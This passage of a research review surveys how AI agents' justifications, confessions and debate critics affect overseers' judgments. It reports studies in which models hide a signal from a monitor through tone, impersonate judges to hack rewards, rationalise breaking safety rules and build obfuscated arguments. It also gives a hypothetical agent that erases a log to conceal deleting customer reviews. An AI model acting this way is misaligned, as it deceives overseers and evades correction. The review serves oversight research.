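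The models were small by 2024 standards, and reviewers had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words. The result shows that ordinary training can make errors more convincing without anyone intending it, but not how large the effect would be with current models and reviewers who take more time.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training for persuasion increased a model's effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and better prompting increased it by as much as 27%. Both worked by getting models to find and use more information. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

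Political questions have no agreed correct answers, so this experiment can't show whether people moved towards or away from the right view. But an agent whose reward depends on persuading the overseer may face similar pressure to make more factual claims and less accurate ones. Cai and colleagues included an information-heavy style based on this work among their 41 techniques, and it had about as much effect as threats. The inaccuracy is therefore more worrying than the style, particularly if the overseer has no time to check the extra claims.

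### When judges did better

Some kinds of explanation have helped judges without misleading them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker was more accurate than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. The researchers gave people these sentences with different kinds of help from the checker.

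When people saw the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the checker too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Accuracy was 91.3% when the checker judged the sentences it was confident about and people with this evidence judged the rest, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm.

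An explanation that stays close to the evidence may also be safe. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), some people saw explanations that extracted parts of the evidence and showed how each contributed to the AI's verdict. They didn't rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the advice. But the researchers warn that an AI could mislead people with carefully selected evidence, and an agent in training would have a reason to do so.

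More hopefully, models may argue better for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first determined which side each of four models took on 145 moral and other subjective questions, keeping only questions the models answered consistently. They then had the models argue both for and against their own views. A judge model sided more often with models arguing for their own views, even when there was no opponent.

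If that held for unfamiliar actions, an agent would find it harder to justify an action it expected to fail. But the judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing, so it may simply have shared the models' opinions. When another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the view of the model that wrote them as clearer and more relevant. And when Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone who disagreed with a model, the model often chose to argue the judge's side, and an agent that did the same would justify whatever the overseer already favoured.

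### From answers to actions

In nearly all these experiments, the judge decided whether an answer or claim was right. None tested an overseer who scores an agent's unfamiliar action before the agent takes it. The value of an action depends on its side effects and on what else the agent could have done, which usually have no bearing on whether an answer is right.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge detailed plans for AI agents, among other tasks. Without AI help, groups of three raters reached the right verdict on 89.7% of unsafe plans. When raters also saw a model's candidate answers, each with a short rationale, this fell to 81.2%, while accuracy on safe plans rose. A lower standard for approval would produce both changes, although the comparison doesn't prove that the rationales caused them. The rationales came from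 an assistant, not from an agent defending its own plan. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, led model judges to pass more failed attempts.

Justifications probably also lower the bar for approving unfamiliar actions, since they did so for charts, scans and photographs, and more weakly for agents' plans. Some of this effect is desirable, because justifications are meant to raise the scores of good unfamiliar actions. The specific percentages don't carry over, because they depend on how hard the questions were, how much the judges could check, and whether anyone had trained the system writing the explanations to win the judges over.

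The wording of the overseer's question may matter as much as the justification. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of why a system refused a request. If the system had two reasons for refusing, an explanation that gives only one of them is true, but fixing that one problem won't get the request through. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three model judges gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations. In pairs where acting on only one explanation would get the request through, these ratings favoured that explanation just 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

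The researchers also asked judges whether changing exactly the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. When asked this, one judge gave ratings that favoured the right explanation about 97% of the time. An overseer could ask whether the facts in a justification are enough for the action to succeed, instead of whether they are true. But the researchers knew which judge to trust with that question only because they could work out the correct answer exactly, which an overseer of unfamiliar actions usually can't do.

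## Whether the stated reason has to be the agent's real reason

An agent can give a correct justification that played no part in its decision to propose the action. Suppose the shop's agent learned in training that engineers tend to approve switching things off before a sale. It proposes switching off the cache out of habit, then looks for supporting evidence and finds the six-hour setting, the failed command and the load test. Its claims about all three are correct and the action works, but the agent would have made the same proposal without this evidence.

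A justification is true if the action will turn out well for the reasons stated, and faithful if those reasons led the agent to choose the action. The table shows the four combinations.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| True | The agent noticed the old prices, read the load test correctly and made its proposal because of them | The agent made its proposal out of habit, then found real facts to support it |
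| False | The agent misread the load test and relied on its mistake | The agent made its proposal out of habit, then invented a load test |

An engineer who opens the load test report will reject both false justifications and accept both true ones, so this check can't show whether the agent gave its real reason. That reason affects what the agent does later. An agent that misread the report will probably drop the proposal once someone corrects it, whereas an agent acting out of habit may look for another argument, or make the same proposal before the next sale, when the database can't handle the traffic.

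Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside a model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that adds one factor to a prompt and checks whether the model's decision changes. The model's explanation is faithful if it mentions the factor exactly when the factor changed the decision. For example, the shop's engineers could add a note that the manager likes simple systems. If the note leads the agent to propose switching off the cache, a faithful justification has to mention the note. The test only covers influences that somebody thinks to add.

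### When the real reason doesn't matter

If the overseer can check everything, there is a good argument for ignoring faithfulness. Approval should measure how useful an action is, and the agent's reasons for proposing it don't change that. The Lean checks that certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't depend on how Alpöge and Claude had found it. Similarly, if the engineer can establish that the agent's claims are correct and sufficient to make the action good, the agent's real reason doesn't matter.

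Requiring the stated reason to be the agent's real reason could also exclude good actions. A faithful justification for the disk-failure warning would have to list hundreds of weak signals. The agent's record on old logs is a better justification, even though the agent didn't use that record to make the prediction.

The weak point is the condition that the agent's claims are enough to justify the action. An overseer can't confirm this by checking those claims, because the agent may have left out a serious harm.

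### Leaving out the point of the action

Suppose the cache's memory also holds the only log of the agent's commands from this morning, one of which deleted some customer reviews. The agent proposes switching off the cache because that will erase the log. MONA wouldn't reward it for planning this, but the agent may have learned to hide mistakes in earlier training. The agent gives the same three reasons as before, and the engineer confirms them and approves the action. Customers do see the right prices, but nobody finds out that the agent deleted the reviews.

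Every statement in that justification is correct. But a faithful justification would have mentioned the log, and the engineer would have copied the log before approving anything.

As Christiano pointed out to Dai, an overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, but an agent trained on approval has a reason to leave that out, since it may get more approval by doing so.

Even a faithful justification, one that gives the agent's real reason, can leave out a harm. The agent might propose restarting the payment service to clear a fault, knowing that the restart will lose every order in progress but giving that no weight. The fault is then its only reason, so a justification that leaves out the lost orders is still faithful. To catch this, the overseer needs informed oversight, which covers everything the agent knows about the action's value, including what didn't affect its decision.

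The engineer could ask the agent directly what else the action will do. The agent would then have to lie to keep the log secret, and the engineer could penalise the lie. But the engineer could detect the lie only by discovering the log some other way.

### Loan summaries that carried a hidden signal

Farquhar and colleagues' Loan Applications task shows how a text can convey a consideration without stating it. The researchers generated short applications for a $5,000 loan, each giving the applicant's age, gender, income, expenses, occupation, education and nationality. They labeled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Income and expenses therefore predict the right label 70% of the time, while nationality always does.

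The agent, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, works in two steps. It first summarises the factors that matter for the decision, without recommending one. It then sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the application, earning 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

A separate, fixed copy of the model rates the summary from 0 to 10 on how far it discusses or hints at nationality, and the agent's penalty is a tenth of that rating. The agent has no private scratchpad, so this monitor reads everything the agent writes.

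With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. To find out how, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application and kept the label the same. The agent's reward fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality even though its summaries didn't mention it.

The agent conveyed the signal through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the agent wrote that she had very little disposable income and that this needed careful consideration. In other negative summaries, the agent pointed out that the applicant's credit history was missing. This was true of every application, so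 the agent could signal a rejection by choosing when to mention it.

A reader who checked those negative summaries line by line would find little to correct. An agent could slant a justification the same way, by mentioning a real uncertainty when it describes the options it wants rejected and omitting that uncertainty when it describes the one it prefers.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4, the most it could get without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its reward. Its summaries were more neutral. Under MONA, the decision that follows a summary does not affect the agent's reward for writing it, so the agent has no reason to put a signal in the summary.

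In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The results barely changed, and the ordinary agent still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, possibly because of earlier safety training, and so rarely tried it. An agent can therefore conceal a reason even if the overseer has never punished it for stating that reason. Rewarding an agent for disclosing its reasons may also fail if it seldom discloses any, because training can only reinforce what the agent tries.

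The signalling also returned in the variant that kept MONA's short-sighted training but based approval on a fixed model's loan decision. The agent learned to influence the fixed model instead of its own later step, which is one reason approval must not depend on outcomes.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary training had produced a private code. They gave the agent's summaries to a fixed model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the fixed model did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was using a tone that any reader would react to. Later, the agent did much better than the fixed model, which suggests it had learned to write signals that it could read better than others.

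MONA's success here doesn't extend to justifications. The summary helped the agent only through a later decision, and MONA cut that link. A justification affects the score of its own step, so slanting it still increases the agent's reward immediately.

### Reasons that fit whatever the agent did

Language models can produce plausible reasons for an action without access to the real ones. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) connected three language models to an agent that adjusts electricity generation using German demand data. After each action, a model wrote one sentence explaining why the agent had chosen it. The model received the agent's estimates and forecast, but not the quantity the agent used to rank its options.

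For each model, the researchers picked 20 cases in which the agent had moved generation the wrong way although its own planner had ranked an opposite move higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong move in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The models described it as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast. They cited correct figures and erred only in assessing the action.

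The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which assumes there was a good reason. Raval and colleagues didn't test a neutral question, and their records don't show how they selected the cases. The rate of 80% to 95% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models would do this elsewhere. But an agent that has to justify its own proposal gets a similar prompt.

An agent can also come up with a justification for breaking a rule. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks that conflicted with their safety rules. In one, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning without air travel, but the fastest train arrived five hours after the deadline. The agent searched for other routes, found none, and decided to book a flight "as an exception".

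Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% to 55%, while the share of tasks it completed rose from 61% to 69%. A model judge rated how strongly each agent rationalised its violations, from 0 to 5. GPT-4o scored 4.6 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 1.6. Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline, but their results are mixed. Llama-3-70B scored 3.5, but its rule-following fell by only three percentage points, less than Qwen3-8B's.

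They also report that asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan made things slightly worse, increasing the drop from 16.6 to 18.0 percentage points. The same request slightly reduced the drop for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o was also the judge, and it may favour reasoning like its own.

In the Tokyo case, the agent may have been entirely faithful, since it named the rule, said it was breaking it and gave urgency as the reason. An overseer who read that could refuse. Faithfulness is valuable here because it lets the overseer see a bad reason, and it doesn't require the agent to reason well.

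### When training bends the reasoning itself

A faithful account of an agent's reasoning is less helpful if the reasoning was motivated. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) distinguishes faithful reasoning from genuine reasoning. Reasoning is motivated rather than genuine when it works towards a conclusion fixed in advance, emphasizing the reasons for it and downplaying those against. A model can accurately record its motivated reasoning, and the record is then faithful but still misleading.

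Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by rewarding behaviour such as answering harmful requests or choosing a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They didn't reward any justifications for that behaviour. They then gave the model a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to support what it had learned to do. In one case, it reasoned that writing a racist essay would benefit society because angry readers would campaign against racism.

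The original Llama 3 8B then served as a monitor. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged an answer when given the answer alone, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases at any stage of training.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and rewarded the unwanted behaviour in every training example. In their main prompt, they also asked the model for its preferred answer before it went through the principles, which encourages it to make excuses for that answer. A stricter prompt improved compliance, but the decline remained in most settings. The result for the stronger monitor is encouraging for overseers more capable than their agents, but it provides little evidence about an agent as capable as its overseer.

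### How often models mention what influenced them

Several studies measure faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and looking at the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an older result, that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed a bias in the order of the answer options without ever mentioning it. Instead, they wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

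Newer models acknowledge what influenced their answers more often, but the rate varies widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier work with the same kinds of hint had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

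A keyword count found that models acknowledged the influence in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it. Part of the gap may exist simply because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. A justification is closer to a final answer than to a chain of thought, because the agent writes it for a reader, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what an overseer would see.

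Agents may be even less likely to state their real reasons, because much of what influences them comes from files and tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of 15 open-weight models on 5,100 samples, in which a preference appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. All 15 models were more likely to follow the preference without mentioning it when it came from a tool. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they were also more likely to do so when they had to infer the preference. Neither of two prompt changes reliably closed these gaps. The tasks were simple enough that a model might not need to write out its reasoning, so models may be more open on harder problems.

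A candid-sounding explanation isn't reliable evidence of an agent's real reason either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged which of several texts a teenager had written, and explained their reasoning after learning the answer. A model blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. But the model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

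### Rewarding honesty separately

An agent might be more open if it were not penalized for admitting something. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to do this. After a model answers, it writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer.

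The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' comparison with an anonymous tip line, in which a model that behaved badly can collect the reward for turning itself in and still keep what it earned from the bad behaviour.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put a word count after each sentence to make the letter look compliant, but some counts were wrong. It then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

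On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If it broke instructions in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess to 22% of those violations.

In the test most relevant to an overseer, OpenAI trained both the model's answers and its confessions against a weak judge that the model could fool. The weak judge rated the answers more highly as training went on, although a stronger evaluator found that they got worse. The confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that satisfies the judge.

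That explanation is less reassuring for omissions. An agent that erased a log doesn't need a consistent story, because it can leave the log out and say it knows of no other effects. OpenAI's format helps by making the model go through its instructions one by one, but an unfamiliar action may cause harm that no instruction mentions. OpenAI also found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, and a confession can't reveal a harm the agent doesn't know about. The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

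Using confessions in approval also creates a conflict. Suppose the agent admits that restarting the payment service will lose orders. The engineer will want to lower the action's score from 0.8 to 0.3, but then the agent loses 0.5 by being honest, and confessing is no longer safe. The engineer could instead block the restart and leave the training score at 0.8, but training would then keep rewarding harmful proposals.

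As a middle course, designers could let the confession lower the action's score but reward the confession itself only for honesty. The agent would then have a reason to avoid actions it would have to confess to. But it would also benefit from not checking an action for harms, because it could then honestly report that it knew of none. OpenAI's results don't cover this arrangement, since the confessions in its experiments never affected the reward for the answer.

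## Debate: adding an opponent to the justification

Christiano objected to Dai that an overseer sometimes needs help seeing why an action is bad, and an agent seeking approval has no reason to give that help. He added that one could extend Dai's idea of attaching reasons all the way to debate, but this did not settle whether debate works.

In debate, a second model argues against the first before the judge decides. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models whose answers people can't check unaided. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

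In the form of debate closest to the justification scheme, the agent is the proposer and submits an action with a justification. A critic reads both and writes an objection, and the judge scores the action after reading all three.

### Splitting the reward

If the judge's score gives the proposer a reward of $r$, between 0 and 1, the critic gets $1 - r$. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. With $c$ for the text of the critique, the earlier formula for an agent that justifies its actions becomes

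$$(a_i, e_i) = \arg\max_{a,\,e}\Big\{ r^{I}(s_i, a) + \min_{c}\, r^{A}(s_i, a, e, c)\Big\}$$

Here $\min_c$ is the lowest approval any critique could produce. In the ideal case, the agent therefore looks for the action and justification that hold up best against the strongest objection, instead of the pair that scores best unopposed. The critique comes before the action, so approval still doesn't depend on the outcome.

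The table applies the rule to the proposal to switch off the cache. It uses hypothetical scores from an engineer who reads only what the two models write.

| Justification | Critique | Agent's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| False | The load test ran with the cache on | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| True | None | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True | A misleading complaint that the engineer half believes | 0.6 | 0.4 |

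The critic gains 0.6 by opening the test report and pointing out the problem, so training rewards it for checking. Suppose the agent could instead propose emptying the cache by hand, which would score 0.5 with a true justification. If the critic exposes the false justification with probability $q$, the agent's expected score for writing it is $0.8 - 0.6q$, which is less than 0.5 when $q$ exceeds one half. Without a critic, the engineer would have to catch more than half of the false justifications to have the same effect.

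The critic also has a reason to mention harms that the agent leaves out, such as losing orders by restarting the payment service. In many experiments the two sides are copies of the same model, so the critic probably has much of the agent's knowledge about an action.

As the last row shows, the rule also rewards the critic for raising undeserved doubt. This does limited damage if spurious complaints lower the scores of true and false justifications by similar amounts, because the agent still scores higher with a true one. The damage is greater if spurious complaints are as persuasive as real objections, because the agent then has little reason to prefer true justifications and may stick to familiar actions that are harder to attack.

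### Early experiments with hidden stories

Much of the early research tested debate on reading comprehension. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about these experiments, describes a typical set-up in which the debaters had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hadn't. The debaters could show the judge quotations that the software had verified. For comparison, a lone consultant argued for an answer the researchers assigned, which was wrong half the time.

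Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges in this kind of experiment. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so part of the benefit probably came from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weaker model judges mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

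An engineer who could open the load test report but hasn't is somewhere between these two situations. A critic that quotes the right line of the report would help this engineer even if it argued badly.

These comparisons also tended to make debate look better than it is, because a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is an unusually bad adviser. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison.

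*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a trained consultant convinced the judge 52% of the time, up from 36%, and suggests that having two sides in training discourages models from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. But explicit refutation didn't seem to affect the judge's decisions, so the judge may have benefited simply from seeing a case for each answer.

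### Training with and without a critic

A trained agent has far more opportunity to learn what fools a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model judge supplies the reward.

The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon passed it, so the setup imitates an overseer who is less capable than the agent.

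In the one-player version, the model reasoned in private, then wrote a solution for the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. This version is the closest trained equivalent of a justification scheme. In the debate version, the same model played both the proposer, who wrote the solution, and the critic, who saw the solution but not the private reasoning. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

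Neither version used the correct answers in training. The researchers used them only for measurement and to train a third model directly on correctness for comparison.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
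| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Without a critic, the model learned to fool its judge. It inserted comments written as if by the judge or an opponent, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating them about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and the correlation between its verdicts and the correct answers steadily fell.

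With a critic, that correlation stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation didn't develop, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Peak accuracy improved by two points, which closed about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. The stability is more useful than the accuracy gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked in order to stop training there.

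Kenton and colleagues ran the one-player version three times and debate four times. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too confident because repeated attempts at one problem aren't independent. They also trained the debating model at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch improved its solutions. Some of the delay in hacking may therefore reflect slower learning.

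Changing how solutions were presented didn't substitute for a critic. Hacking happened faster when the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. When the proposer had to divide its solution into short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly.

### A critic that fools the judge

The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed when this happened.

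Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words fixed this, with similar results for all three limits. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic without some such restriction will probably hack the judge. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, which is the kind the judge most needs help with.

Even with the limit, the critic was not very candid. The researchers at first told it to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it got no reward for conceding. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. It behaved the same way when told explicitly to argue against the solution.

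Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer's solutions improve. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side regardless of guilt, and they discard its output after training. An overseer who wants to read critiques of real proposals can't accept lies as readily.

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar mathematics experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The two results are compatible, because a critic can make a judge's verdicts less accurate even if the proposer still does better when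 it is right.

It is also unclear how much the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did no better with fixed critics than with no critic, so they consider training both sides essential. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the most successful. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

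In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by supporting the solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly at persuading the judge, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent, or too hard to change, for the critic to learn from.

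### When a judge makes good use of a critic

Elasky and colleagues directly compared debate with open consultancy, without training any of the models. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution and then argued for its view, whereas the critic in the DeepMind experiment had to disagree.

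The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score, in percentage points. This measure gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
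| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other three pairings, the critic reduced by 7.3 to 10 points the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. One-sided justifications tend to make judges more willing to accept any solution, right or wrong. A good critic helps an overseer by counteracting this for wrong solutions in particular.

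Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful pairings, judges checked the work themselves in at least 78% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its reviewed correct verdicts under consultancy. With a critic present, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were evidence.

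Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so these results can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They added a mathematics task in June 2026. *When does debate help a weak judge*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. The judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability, so a critic with the same blind spots as the agent would not correct them. The independent check seems to matter more than the amount of argument, since on the programming problems, judges who heard from two separate consultants still scored lower than judges who heard a debate.

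### People and weaker models as judges

Human overseers may respond to debate differently from models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words.

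Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single consultant. This is encouraging, but judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. The consultants also had to argue for the false statement half the time, which made this a harder test of one-sided advice than open consultancy would be.

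Groups of people did even better. When the researchers combined individual verdicts after a debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

Most of the weaker models gained little or got worse. When no belief was planted in the instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already got most of the answers right without a debate, so they had less to gain from one than people did, and the debate also exposed them to a skilled defence of the false statement.

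An agent's overseer would face the same difficulty whenever the agent proposed a good action, because the critic would still have to argue against it. People may judge these debates better than models do, but they are much slower, and training an agent can take many thousands of verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect models to do most of the judging, while people set the rules and audit the results.

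Some researchers would have the models cooperate instead of compete. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models with different answers look for the source of their disagreement, and let either one adopt the other's answer. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy on expert-level questions this way, compared with 49.2% with debate. But the researchers assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. A cooperative critic would work well with an honest agent, but an agent whose reward depends on approval could benefit from persuading the critic to agree.

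### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on the critic being able to find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments with human debaters in which the critic often could not. A dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument, one that both sides know reaches a false conclusion but whose flaw neither can locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it has prime factors other than itself, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that they exist picks some number $X$ and makes two claims:

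1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than $X$.

At least one claim must be false, but an honest opponent could reliably identify it only if they could factor the number. The opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way.

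Suppose each claim in such an argument splits into two, and the critic must guess which half contains the flaw. After ten splits, the critic reaches the flaw in about one debate in a thousand. The others end at a true statement, and the judge sides with the proposer.

The shop's agent could do this without intending to. Suppose it adds up forecasts for 400 kinds of request to argue that the database can handle the sale. The critic is confident from experience that the total is too low, but each forecast looks reasonable. If one of the 400 is wrong and the engineer checks ten, the chance of finding it is 1 in 40. The engineer would see almost the same thing if all 400 were right and the critic had objected without good reason.

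Checking whether an argument reflects the agent's real reasons doesn't show whether people can trust it either. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest expert may rely on intuition from long experience, then have to construct a quite different argument that a layperson can follow. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough that a search would find even one flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

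### Estimating where the flaw might be

A critic that can't find a flaw may still be able to say how much it trusts each part of an argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, built a form of debate on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The prover, who takes the proposer's part, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, who replaces the critic, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
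3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too low or too high.
4. The two repeat this for the chosen claim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

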